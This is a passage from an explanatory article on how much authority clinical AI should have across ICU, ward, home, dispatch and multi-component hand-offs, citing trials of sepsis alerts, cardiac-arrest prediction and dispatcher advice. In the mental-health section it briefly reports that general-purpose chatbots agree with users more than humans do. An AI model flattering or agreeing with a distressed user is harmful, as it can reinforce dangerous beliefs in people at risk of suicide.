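The insulin pump's algorithm has more authority over the dose than Doctronic's software, which can't change a dose. The algorithm's errors can also be deadly, because nobody can remove insulin that the pump has delivered. But it can detect the effect of each decision within an hour or two and reduce or stop delivery, while an alarm prompts the person to eat some sugar. If Doctronic renews a drug that no longer suits the patient, the harm may take months to appear, and the company may never hear of it.

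The other difference is who sets the limits and for whom. A clinician who knows the patient sets up an insulin pump, while Doctronic's list of drugs and rules for escalation are the same for everyone in Utah, apart from what patients report about themselves. The proposed visits at day 60 or day 90 would make the two more alike, since the AI would then renew a drug only between appointments at which a physician had reconsidered it. The original prescriber could go further and write the limits into the prescription. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the prescription might allow two automatic renewals of apixaban, provided he has had a normal kidney test in the past six months.

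## Watching patients in hospital and at home

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor shows whether the dose is working, but with most other illnesses someone has to notice that the patient is getting worse and decide what to do. The amount of this work that software can do alone depends heavily on where the patient is.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has pneumonia. Over four hours her heart rate rises from 85 to 115 and her breathing quickens. She may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The signs are the same in intensive care, on a general ward and at home, but the chance that someone acts on them in time differs greatly.

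| | Intensive care | General ward | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon someone can respond | Almost at once | Within minutes, if the alert reaches a nurse who is free | After an ambulance journey, or the next working day |
| Available data | Continuous traces and frequent blood tests | Vital signs every few hours, some blood tests, nurses' notes | Readings from a cuff or wearable device, and what the patient reports |
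| Can a clinician examine her? | Yes | Yes, after a short wait | Not without a visit |
| If the software misses the change | A nurse at the bedside will probably see it | The next round of observations may reveal it | Nobody may know until she or her family calls |
| Suitable modes | Automate measurement and some narrow adjustments; augment diagnosis | Automate measurement and the call for help; augment diagnosis and treatment | Automate measurement and urgent escalation; augment decisions that can wait |

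Software can have the most authority in intensive care, even though the patients there are the sickest, because a nurse is close enough to see and correct a mistake. Some ventilators adjust themselves to the patient's breathing. Closed-loop pumps can adjust the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure to keep the pressure near a target that a clinician has set.

A safe setting doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. *INTELLiPOWER*, a trial in three Dutch intensive care units and one in Switzerland, gave patients three hours each of closed-loop and conventional ventilation, in random order. According to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, the closed loop reduced the energy delivered to the lungs in patients who were not breathing for themselves, but made no difference across the whole group.

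### Sepsis alerts on the ward

Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that when Wong, Otles and others tested the model independently in 2021, it detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its positive results were correct. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

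Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it did better than the first version at every site. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

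At the University of Michigan, the site with the lowest AUC, those rates mean that about 410 patients develop sepsis among 10,000 encounters. The model flags 246 of them and misses 164, and it also flags about 1,630 patients who don't have sepsis. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance, because it has no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model warned of about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

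The threshold score that identified 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients, or get far more alerts, than it expected.

The model recalculates each score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger repeated alerts. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

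For the patients it correctly flagged, the model's typical lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at one site to 7.1 hours at another. Wong and colleagues measured this lead up to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in sepsis treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But *Integrating Precision Sepsis Risk Stratification Into Systems-Based Antimicrobial Stewardship* describes a multicentre study in which antibiotics were strongly associated with survival among the highest-risk patients, while modest delays were not linked to extra deaths among those at low risk.

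These numbers are a good reason to choose augmentation. If the software ordered antibiotics for everyone it flagged, about three to seven patients without sepsis would receive them for each patient with it. A nurse who examines flagged patients, such as the woman with pneumonia, can identify many of the false alarms within minutes, and a nurse on a ward can usually do this.

### Whether the alerts help patients

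Sepsis alerts can speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients in which an alert also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital that already treated patients quickly, an alert cut the median from 50 to 46 minutes.

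It is much less certain that surveillance software saves lives. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomized trials and combined the most comparable ones. The odds of death with alerts from predictive models were 1.22 times those with standard care, but the data were compatible with anything from a 39% reduction to more than a doubling. Continuous monitoring of vital signs looked more promising, with odds 0.70 times as high, though the range again included both benefit and harm. The direct comparisons of deaths under continuous monitoring covered 927 patients, but detecting a reduction of one-fifth would take about 8,262.

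Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison as very low, so the review doesn't show that alerts are useless. It still shows that a hospital can't infer a benefit from a model's accuracy. An accurate alert doesn't help the patient if clinicians already know about the problem, nobody is responsible for responding, or the response comes too late.

The most encouraging randomized result comes from CONCERN, a system that calculates risk from the way nurses document their patients. A worried nurse checks a patient more often and at unusual times, and the software detects that pattern. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that in a year-long trial of more than 60,000 patients, the risk of death was over 35% lower with CONCERN. Patients were also about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted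 sooner. The system would have appeared to fail if a hospital had judged it only by whether it reduced intensive care transfers.

Columbia also announced that hospital stays were more than half a day shorter. The trial's researchers later corrected the length-of-stay result, and the adjusted reduction is about 4%. The trial included both intensive care units and ordinary wards, so its results aren't specific to wards.

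Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied three South Korean hospitals that had no rapid response team, a harder setting. The software, DeepCARS, calculates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours from four routine vital signs. It alerted nurses and doctors, but the hospitals added no staff and didn't require any particular response. Across 164,761 admissions, after adjustment for differences between patients, cardiac arrests on the ward were 21% less common and deaths in hospital were 15% less common than before the hospitals introduced the software.

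Arrests fell from about 1.44 to 1.15 per 1,000 admissions, or about one fewer in every 3,500. The rate of arrests that left a patient with a poor neurological outcome hardly changed, at about 0.9 per 1,000 in both periods. These figures are unadjusted, and the later patients were somewhat older and sicker. Still, they suggest that most of the fall in deaths came from patients who never had an arrest on the ward. Staff may have treated those patients earlier because of the alerts, or care may have improved over the years for other reasons. The study mostly compared earlier patients with later ones, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Four of its nine authors also worked for the software's maker. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* sets out the plan for a randomized trial of this kind of software, which could separate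 the effect of the alerts from other improvements in care.

### Measuring and interpreting

In all three settings, software can usually take the measurement alone, even when a person should decide what it means. A technician can check a heart rate of 115 against another device, and software can often recognise the faulty signal from a loose sensor. But the same heart rate could mean sepsis, bleeding, pain or a recent walk to the bathroom. To choose between them, someone needs information that the sensor doesn't collect, such as whether the woman with pneumonia is confused or her skin is cold. Safavi-Naini and colleagues make the same distinction for the heart patch.

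*AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025) draws on an earlier study that asked 61 intensive care nurses and physicians and 19 data scientists how far AI should take over each task. The participants favoured the most automation for monitoring patients' data, less for analysing it, and only partial automation for diagnosing and prescribing.

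Automating the measurement also has a drawback. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that nurses could leave the bedside without missing critical events, which would give them more freedom in a confining job, but they also warn of the "out of the loop" problem, in which people who only supervise a system gradually become worse at noticing when it fails. A nurse who takes a patient's pulse also sees the patient's face. CONCERN depends on this kind of attention, so a hospital that automated its nurses' observations could weaken the information CONCERN uses.

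Vital signs alone can miss what people at the bedside notice. Britain introduced Martha's Rule after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff had not acted on her family's concerns. According to *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need*, the rule lets anyone who is alarmed, including relatives, start an urgent clinical review. *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* describes a study of English care homes in which 62% of the early warning scores taken because staff were worried about a resident were low. Some of those worries were probably unfounded, but a low score is not a good reason to dismiss them all.

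A ward can also automate the call for help while leaving the interpretation to people. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul set up software that summons the medical emergency team when a patient's warning score is high enough. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports that the time between the abnormal signs and the team's activation fell significantly. The nurse no longer has to persuade a senior colleague to come. The team still examines the patient before treating her, so a false alarm takes up some of the team's time but does the patient little harm.

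When alerting software misses a patient, the clinician has nothing to review, as with software that prepares orders. On a ward, scheduled observations limit the harm from a miss. Hospitals should be very reluctant to reduce those observations, even if the software seems to be working well, because those checks are how staff would discover its misses.

### The gap between visits

A patient at home has no scheduled observations to rely on. Someone who sees a doctor for 15 minutes every three months spends one hour a year with a clinician and lives with the illness for the other 8,759. Symptoms change, people stop taking tablets, and complications develop. Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that most deterioration happens between appointments.

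An AI agent could watch a patient continuously, even when no clinician is available to respond. If it detects a dangerous change at 3 a.m. and alerts a clinic that opens at 9, the patient is no safer for those six hours. In an emergency, the software should either tell the patient to call an ambulance or alert a service that is open all night, without waiting for approval. Augmentation works well for slow changes, because a clinician can review the case the next day.

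False alarms are also a bigger problem at home, because fewer people there are seriously ill. At Emory, the Epic model caught 60% of sepsis cases and cleared 94% of the other patients. About 3.5% of patients had sepsis, so a quarter of those it flagged were real cases. At home, perhaps 1 person in 1,000 has sepsis on a given day. If a similar tool worked equally well there, then of every 1,000 people monitored it would flag about 60 without sepsis and have a 60% chance of catching the one who had it, so only about 1 alert in 100 would be real. An agent that sent an ambulance for every alert would soon overwhelm the service, and people who got repeated false alarms might start to ignore them. It would be better for the agent to ask further questions first, or to have a nurse call.

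### Blood pressure at home

High blood pressure suits home care because it is easy to measure with a cuff and the harm usually builds up over years. If the software misses a moderately high reading one day, it can catch the problem the next. The need is also great. PHTI reports that nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure and that only one in four of them has it under control, even though effective treatments are mostly cheap.

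The evidence gets weaker as the software gets more authority. When software displays readings or recommends a change for a clinician to approve, randomized trials have found better adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in blood pressure. For software that acts under supervision, PHTI cites a pilot of an autonomous coaching programme in which blood pressure also fell. The pilot had no comparison group, and people often join such programmes when their readings are unusually high, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The programme gave lifestyle advice, which is much safer to automate than a change of dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not cleared any product to start and adjust medicines without oversight.

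PHTI treats trials of advisory software as part of a growing case for more autonomous software. Those trials support the quality of the software's recommendations, but a clinician could reject a bad one. A trial of automatic dose changes would have to track fainting, falls and kidney problems as well as how long it takes to bring blood pressure under control. It should also include people who rarely see a doctor, because they have the most to gain and there are fewer chances for someone to notice a mistake in their treatment.

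Until such a trial exists, a clinic could reasonably automate readings, reminders and warnings about dangerous values. A clinician could approve dose changes in a daily batch, which would delay treatment by a day at most. If the clinic has too few clinicians even for that, the argument for letting software make small dose changes within set limits is stronger, for the same reason that supports automatic medicine renewals.

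### Automated calls after surgery

After an operation, a hospital may use an automated telephone call to ask the patient about pain, fever, bleeding and the state of the wound. The software then either closes the case or escalates it to a nurse. Closing a case is automation, because no clinician hears the answers. The hospital needs to know how often the software closes cases that needed attention and how often it escalates cases that didn't.

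As an illustration, suppose the software calls 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a problem that needs care. It escalates 45 of the 50, missing 10% of the problems, and unnecessarily escalates 140 of the 950 patients who are recovering normally, or about 15%. Nurses then have 185 people to call back instead of 1,000, which is much less work provided that the queue doesn't grow faster than they can clear it. Overall accuracy is a bad measure for this task, because the software scores 85.5%, while closing every case without escalating any would score 95%.

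Missed cases are hard to find afterwards. In this example, 5 of the 815 closed cases needed attention, so a nurse who called 100 of those patients at random would most likely find none. Before the hospital gives the software authority to close cases, nurses should also call every patient, without seeing the software's conclusions, until they have recorded enough complications to measure the miss rate. The acceptable number of misses depends on the operation and on whether the patient has another appointment soon. A wound infection that goes unnoticed for two days is usually treatable, but internal bleeding may not be.

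### ADVOCATE

In January 2026 the US health research agency ARPA-H announced ADVOCATE, a programme to develop an AI agent for cardiovascular disease that would do much more than handle calls or blood pressure readings. According to PHTI, the aim is to produce the first FDA-authorised agentic AI that can provide specialty care around the clock.

Such an agent would directly address the gap between visits, but "specialty care" covers tasks that need different modes. Adjusting a water tablet for someone with heart failure can often wait until morning, so a clinician could approve it. New chest pain is too urgent to wait for approval, so the agent would have to direct the patient to emergency care immediately. A single authorisation for the whole agent would give little assurance of its safety unless the evidence covered each task separately, in patients at home.

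### Mental health chatbots and coping support

People with a lasting illness may need someone to help them cope with it, and their relationship with that person can be part of the treatment. Besides supplying exercises, a therapist notices when a patient avoids a subject, and she can challenge a distorted belief because the patient trusts her. A chatbot may imitate some of this, but many people use general-purpose chatbots that were not designed for therapy. PHTI cites an estimate that these chatbots are 50% more sycophantic than humans, meaning more inclined to agree with the user, which is dangerous when the user is convinced that their family would be better off without them.

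Chatbots built for therapy are more promising. In 2025 researchers published the first randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. But to show that such a chatbot can replace a therapist, a trial would have to compare the two and follow patients long enough to see who relapses or drops out. In the meantime, it makes sense for a therapist to lead treatment while a chatbot helps the patient practise exercises between sessions.

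The chatbot would also need a way to get human help for a user in crisis. An estimated 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that indicate suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI data that PHTI cites. Nobody could read every message at that scale, so software has to do the first check. It should connect a user at immediate risk to a crisis service straight away, because a therapist who reads the conversation at the next appointment may be too late.

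## Why authority changes when one component hands over to another

When a chatbot connects a suicidal user to a crisis service, the case passes from software to a person who can ask questions and send help. This is a hand-off, a point where one component or person passes a case and some responsibility for it to another. The recipient may be able to do much more than the sender but know much less about the case. A component's share of the decision can therefore grow or shrink at a hand-off even if the component itself hasn't changed.

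### From a heartbeat to an ambulance

Safavi-Naini and colleagues describe a case like that of the man with the heart patch. In their version, one component reduces an abnormal trace to a set of clinical features, and another uses those features to propose what the abnormality might be and how urgent it is. The system requests an ambulance only after the clinician confirms that the situation is dangerous.

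All the modes in the table below come from their account except the last. They don't name a mode for the ambulance request, but it is augmentation because a clinician has to approve it first.

| Step | Recipient | Mode | What can be undone | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | Feature-extraction software | Automation | Nothing, if the patch loses a stretch of signal | Nobody at the time |
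| Extract features | Classification software | Automation | Everything, if the clinic keeps the raw signal and someone notices the mistake | Anyone who opens the raw signal |
| Propose a diagnosis and an urgency | Clinician | Augmentation | Everything, until the clinician acts | The clinician, if she can see the tracing |
| Send a summary | Clinician | Automation for routine alerts, augmentation if the classification has serious consequences | The summary, but not what the clinician has already done because of it | The clinician, but only for what the summary includes |
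| Ask about symptoms and tablets | Patient | Augmentation | A wrong answer, if the man notices it | The man, who knows how he feels but not what the software should have asked |
| Request an ambulance | Ambulance service | Augmentation | The journey, but not the delay to other patients | The clinician beforehand; afterwards perhaps nobody |

Safavi-Naini and colleagues count all three authority modes in this case, but they don't assign monitoring to any step they name. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study, found that dispatchers have difficulty improving their assessments because they get no feedback on them. A monitoring step would be easy to add. Software could compare each ambulance request with the hospital's eventual diagnosis and send the clinician and the dispatcher a monthly report.

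There is good evidence that software can do the early steps well. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared an AI model, DeepRhythmAI, with certified technicians on 14,606 recordings that lasted two weeks on average. Panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the findings. The software missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 44.3 for the technicians. But the software also raised more false alarms, typically 12 per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5 for the technicians.

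Removing the technician who reviews an algorithm's findings changes what the next person has to do. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a trial of home screening with a wearable patch, an algorithm picked out possible arrhythmias and technicians at the patch's manufacturer reviewed them. The research team received a report and did not reread the tracings, so a technician was the last person to look at them. If a clinic sends the algorithm's findings straight to a doctor, either the doctor takes over rejecting false alarms or nobody does it.

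### How much the recipient can check

Suppose the classification software reports "fast atrial fibrillation, urgent". A cardiologist with the tracing on her screen can see whether the software has mistaken a muscle tremor for an arrhythmia, so she can treat the report as advice. At night, the same report may go to a nurse who can't open the tracing and so has little basis for overruling it. The report then has more influence on the decision.

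The man may know that he has just run upstairs. He can correct the software if the message includes a question about what he was doing, but he has no chance to mention the stairs if it contains only an instruction to go to hospital.

A recipient elsewhere in the care system may not judge the case at all. According to *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*, a medical dispatcher in Copenhagen decides how urgent a call is, and a technical dispatcher sends vehicles to match. The technical dispatcher handles logistics but, as a person, could still query a request that looked odd. Software that assigns crews would do so only if someone had programmed it to, so an "urgent" label that is advice to a cardiologist works as a command in the software.

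### What dispatchers did with AI advice

A recipient who can check an output may also disregard it when it is right. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial at Copenhagen's emergency call centre in 2018 and 2019. Software analysed each call and estimated every second whether someone was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the dispatcher saw an alert, except in the control group. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

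The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software flagged a suspected arrest that a national registry later confirmed. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 93.1% of the calls with a visible alert and 90.5% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the software typically raised its alert about 20 seconds earlier. In 22 calls, the dispatcher missed an arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

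The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, since about 82% of the alerts shown to them were false. The software also gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher couldn't tell whether an alert came from something important in the call or from an error in recognising the caller's words. The software's declared mode was augmentation, but it had almost no effective authority.

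This trial can't rule out a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the analysis, so the difference could not have reached 10 points even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. The software is also several years old, and dispatchers might respond differently to a version with fewer false alarms.

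*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews research published from 2021 to August 2026 and identifies only one other randomized trial. That trial, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,245 occasions at two Swedish centres when several low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients to compare and pressed a button. In the AI group, the screen then showed which of them had the highest predicted risk.

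This advice strongly influenced dispatchers, who sent the ambulance to the software's first choice in 80.9% of cases when they could see the ranking and 54.0% when they couldn't. The effect on accuracy was smaller. The ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by vital signs staff measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the ranking and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have scored 55.7%. The improvement was barely statistically significant, the trial ended before it reached its planned size, and some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when the screen showed no ranking. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high.

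Both tools are augmentation, so dispatchers probably followed one far more than the other because the situations differed. In Copenhagen the alert interrupted a dispatcher who was already forming a view from the caller's answers, while the Swedish dispatcher asked for help when choosing between patients who seemed about equally ill. The Swedish dispatchers also decided faster with the ranking, typically in 96 seconds instead of 202. That is good for the patient who gets the ambulance, but it could also mean that dispatchers discussed the choice less with the nurses who had taken the calls.

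### When the next action is harder to undo

A hand-off can turn a finding into an action. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of predictive and agentic systems, argues that human oversight is most meaningful just before an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences. A nominal review at the end of the process is much less useful. The same output may therefore need closer checking after a hand-off than before it.

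Suppose the finding of atrial fibrillation goes to a general practitioner who books a clinic visit. If the finding is wrong, the clinic can correct it. A mistake matters more if the finding goes to a hospital doctor who is considering an electric shock to restore the normal rhythm, because the shock carries its own risks and cannot be undone.

Asking the man at home whether he has taken his anticoagulant does no harm. But if he has forgotten that he already took it, a follow-up message telling him to take the tablet will lead him to take a double dose.

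When an output passes to another system in the wider ecosystem, its authority can change without any information about the change reaching the component that produced it. An urgency score may put a patient at the top of a clinic's work list, and the clinic can reorder the list a minute later. If the clinic connects the same score to a dispatch system, the score sends him an ambulance crew that might have gone to someone else. The service can call the crew back, but the other patient will still have waited longer. In the situations that Spangler and colleagues studied, patients typically waited about 45 minutes for an ambulance, and sending one to any of them made the others wait longer.

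### When information is lost

A useful summary has to leave things out, and whoever decides what to omit makes part of the next person's decision. In the AMALFI trial, a tracing counted as atrial fibrillation only if the abnormal rhythm lasted at least 30 seconds. That rule is sensible for screening, but a neurologist investigating an unexplained stroke might want to know about ten 20-second episodes. If she reads only that the patch found no atrial fibrillation, she has no reason to ask about them.

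Patients' answers lose detail too. The man might reply, "I think so, the white ones," when asked whether he has taken his tablets. If the software stores this as "yes", the next component will treat an unsure answer about an unidentified tablet as confirmation that he has taken his anticoagulant.

In an emergency call, some of the information may never reach the software. Lee and colleagues describe a later analysis in which the cardiac arrests missed by an AI detection system often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. A human dispatcher may hear that a caller is struggling with the language and ask again. Crew-assignment software that receives only an address and a priority code has no information about whether the code came from a confused conversation.

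Uncertainty is especially easy to lose in a handover. A classifier may give a 55% probability that a rhythm is dangerous, but the next component receives only the category "urgent". Passing on the confidence level helps only if the recipient uses it. In the Swedish trial, a coloured marker showed dispatchers whether the software's confidence was high or low. The software's first choice was the sickest patient 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often, in 81.7% and 80.3% of cases.

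### When someone else becomes accountable

The clinician who confirms the ambulance request takes responsibility for a decision that the software had only proposed. That decision may depend on work she couldn't inspect, such as an earlier step that discarded part of the signal before she saw the case. Mache and colleagues interviewed a nurse who would welcome software that coordinated the next steps automatically but would still want to know what it had done.

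A message can also make the patient responsible for monitoring himself. When the software closes the alert and tells him to ring if he feels worse, he has to notice the change and make the call. He may be asleep, or he may not want to bother anyone. The clinic's records will show a completed case, even though the monitoring has only passed to him.

An ambulance service has duties to everyone in its area, not just to the clinic's patients. One service might ring the man and assess him again before it sends a crew, which reduces the authority of the clinic's software. Another might accept the request because a clinician has already confirmed it. The same message can therefore have different effects in neighbouring regions. There is also a risk that the clinic relies on the service to reassess the man while the service assumes the clinic has already done so.

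If the recipient is software, the organisation that runs it has to be accountable, because software can't be. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing frameworks don't clearly settle who is accountable when an AI-supported action contributes to harm. The legal position may also change with the recipient, but either way the clinic and the ambulance service need a practical agreement about who checks what.

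### Why authority does not add up

When a chain of components ends with a clinician's approval, she can approve only the choices she knows about. The chain may look like augmentation, but its authority cannot be judged from the last component alone.

Suppose the feature-extraction software discards a few seconds of a dangerous rhythm as noise. The classifier never receives them, and the summary reads "atrial fibrillation, not urgent". The clinician reads it carefully, agrees and schedules a routine appointment. She made the decision about the atrial fibrillation, but the software alone ruled out the dangerous rhythm. Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't have helped, because everything in it was accurate.

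Safavi-Naini and colleagues describe the same problem further along a chain. A clinician may work with an advisory component at the start without knowing that a later component makes the diagnosis automatically. The chain as a whole then has more authority than she realises, and possibly more than anyone has approved for its parts.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose one component extracts the features correctly 98% of the time, another classifies the rhythm correctly 95% of the time, and a third writes a correct summary 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, the chance that all three are right is

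0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.903.

Each of the three components is right at least 95% of the time, but the chain is right 90.3% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, about 97 go wrong, compared with 50 for the weakest component alone. A hospital that bought the components might not expect an error rate this high.

Real errors are rarely independent. A loose patch produces a poor signal, which can mislead all three components in the same case. In 1,000 cases, the components make 20, 50 and 30 errors. If no two errors fall in the same case, 100 cases go wrong and the chain is right 90% of the time. If the errors overlap as much as possible, only 50 cases go wrong and the chain is right 95% of the time. Correlated errors can therefore make the chain more accurate than multiplying the components' accuracies suggests.

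Correlated errors do harm when one part of the chain is supposed to check another. Suppose a reviewer is shown the 97 wrong cases. If she catches 80% of them, about 19 remain. If the poor signal or misleading story that caused the software's errors also fools her, she may catch only 20%, leaving about 78.

Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, found signs of this in Norway. Their AI model used the words of emergency calls along with hospital and prescription records, and overall it correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of calls from people who weren't having one. At that rate, it would have ruled out stroke in about 33 of the 41 calls they examined in which emergency operators had wrongly suspected one. It did so in only 9, and made the same mistake as the operators in the other 32.

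The model did better on strokes that the operators had missed, detecting 9 of 14. At its overall detection rate of 81.0%, it would have detected about 11, but that difference is too small to mean much. Both groups of calls are small, and Iversen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Still, to work out how useful a second opinion will be, a hospital has to measure how often it is right when the first is wrong, which can't be worked out from its overall accuracy. A check is more likely to help if it uses different information, as when a nurse rings the man and hears that he is out of breath.

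Combining the best components doesn't guarantee the best system. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* describes a system built from the best-performing component for each task, which made worse diagnoses than systems whose components scored lower. The researchers analysed its errors on 1,190 test cases and traced the failure to poor information flow between components. The models tested are now old, but newer ones could fail for the same reason if each leaves out information the next one needs.

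### The most-restrictive rule

Safavi-Naini and colleagues propose that a chain of components should not present its output with more authority than its most restrictive component has, unless explicit governance takes account of how the whole chain behaves. In the atrial fibrillation case, recording and feature extraction are automated, but classification is only augmentation. The chain may therefore advise the clinician but may not send an ambulance by itself.

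A clinic could easily make the mistake of letting a classifier act alone without anyone deciding that it is good enough to do so. The clinic might buy a classifier that has done well as an adviser to cardiologists, then connect it to a dispatch system because the software allows it. The rule would prevent this by requiring someone to make that decision openly.

The rule gives less protection against hidden omissions, because it limits what the chain may do at the end but lets the components at the start stay in automation mode. The chain that dropped the dangerous rhythm complied with the rule, because a clinician approved its output. A clinic would also need to tell the clinician what the earlier components can discard and let her see what they have discarded.

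The rule could limit most chains to augmentation, because a single advisory component restricts everything the chain produces, and longer chains are more likely to contain one. If the classifier may only advise, then even booking a repeat recording for the man needs a clinician's approval. The clinician could soon have hundreds of such requests to confirm, and would probably start approving them without reading them.

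The stronger reply is that the rule sets a default and allows exceptions. The clinic could test the whole chain on the narrow task of booking repeat recordings and authorise it to do that without approval, while the ambulance request still went to a clinician. Clinicians would then have fewer requests to confirm and more time to think about each one. A weaker reply is that the rule adds little work today. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic systems in health care as already operating under near-total human oversight. This reply becomes less persuasive as more systems begin to act alone, as Utah plans for its prescribing pilots.

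This makes the rule workable but leaves much of the difficulty to "explicit governance", which Safavi-Naini and colleagues do not specify in detail. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) suggests that it could take the form of a register naming an accountable owner and a permitted scope for every agent, and a separate layer of software to manage communication between agents and settle conflicts. In the paper's simulations, the full framework reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, but the simulations relied on assumed rates of incidents and detection. A register would at least show the clinic whom to ask about each component, but the clinic would still have to test the whole chain to find out whether the components are safe together.

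Liu and Liu would tie a system's authority to evidence from the place where it runs, and withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions when the conditions behind that evidence no longer hold. If the man's patch comes loose, for example, a chain that normally books recordings on its own could go back to asking a nurse.

The rule needs an order from most to least restrictive, and monitoring doesn't fit into it. If monitoring were ranked as the most restrictive mode because it has no influence on the current decision, adding a component that audits last month's ambulance requests would reduce the whole chain to monitoring, and the chain could no longer advise anyone. Adding the agent that retrieves laboratory values, which Safavi-Naini and colleagues also class as monitoring, would have the same effect.

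The best reply is to apply the rule only to components whose output can affect the current case. The retrieval agent is one of these, but it causes no problem because its mode is automation. The monthly audit is not, and it needs its own limits. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats a system's autonomy and the impact of its work as separate scales, and would base the strictness of governance on both. A clinic could likewise record that the audit has no authority over today's patients but may have a large effect on next month's. If the audit's results automatically adjusted the classifier's threshold, that adjustment would be automation and would need its own approval.

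Waiting for confirmation may not always be safer, although the rule treats less authority as the cautious choice. Safavi-Naini and colleagues require confirmation before sending an ambulance because they consider that step irreversible. But a service can often turn an ambulance round, while nobody can undo the harm to a patient who needed one and didn't get it. Human dispatchers also miss emergencies. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, they fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call.

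The Danish trial gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If dispatchers in both groups had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent ambulances with lights and sirens on 1,519 more journeys, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest. The trial did not measure how many of the 54 patients would have survived because of the earlier response, or how many other patients would have waited dangerously long, so it cannot show whether the extra journeys would be worthwhile.

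Defenders of the rule can reply that confirmation doesn't have to wait until the clinic opens. Safavi-Naini and colleagues would let the system send its request to another person, or to another agent with proven competence in the next task. For the man with the patch, that could be a nurse at an all-night service. If nobody answers within a set time, the system could ring him, and if he doesn't answer either, it could request the ambulance itself. The clinic would have to authorise that last step in advance, which the rule permits as an exception.

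Having a person confirm the request before it goes out works well when there are a few minutes to spare, as there usually are with a fast but stable rhythm. In a cardiac arrest, any confirmation delays help that the patient needs immediately. If an alarm reliably indicates an arrest, it would be better to send the request at once and let a person cancel it. The alarm would have to be much more accurate than the Danish one, because false alarms would occupy crews that other patients need.

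## Specifying and testing a hand-off

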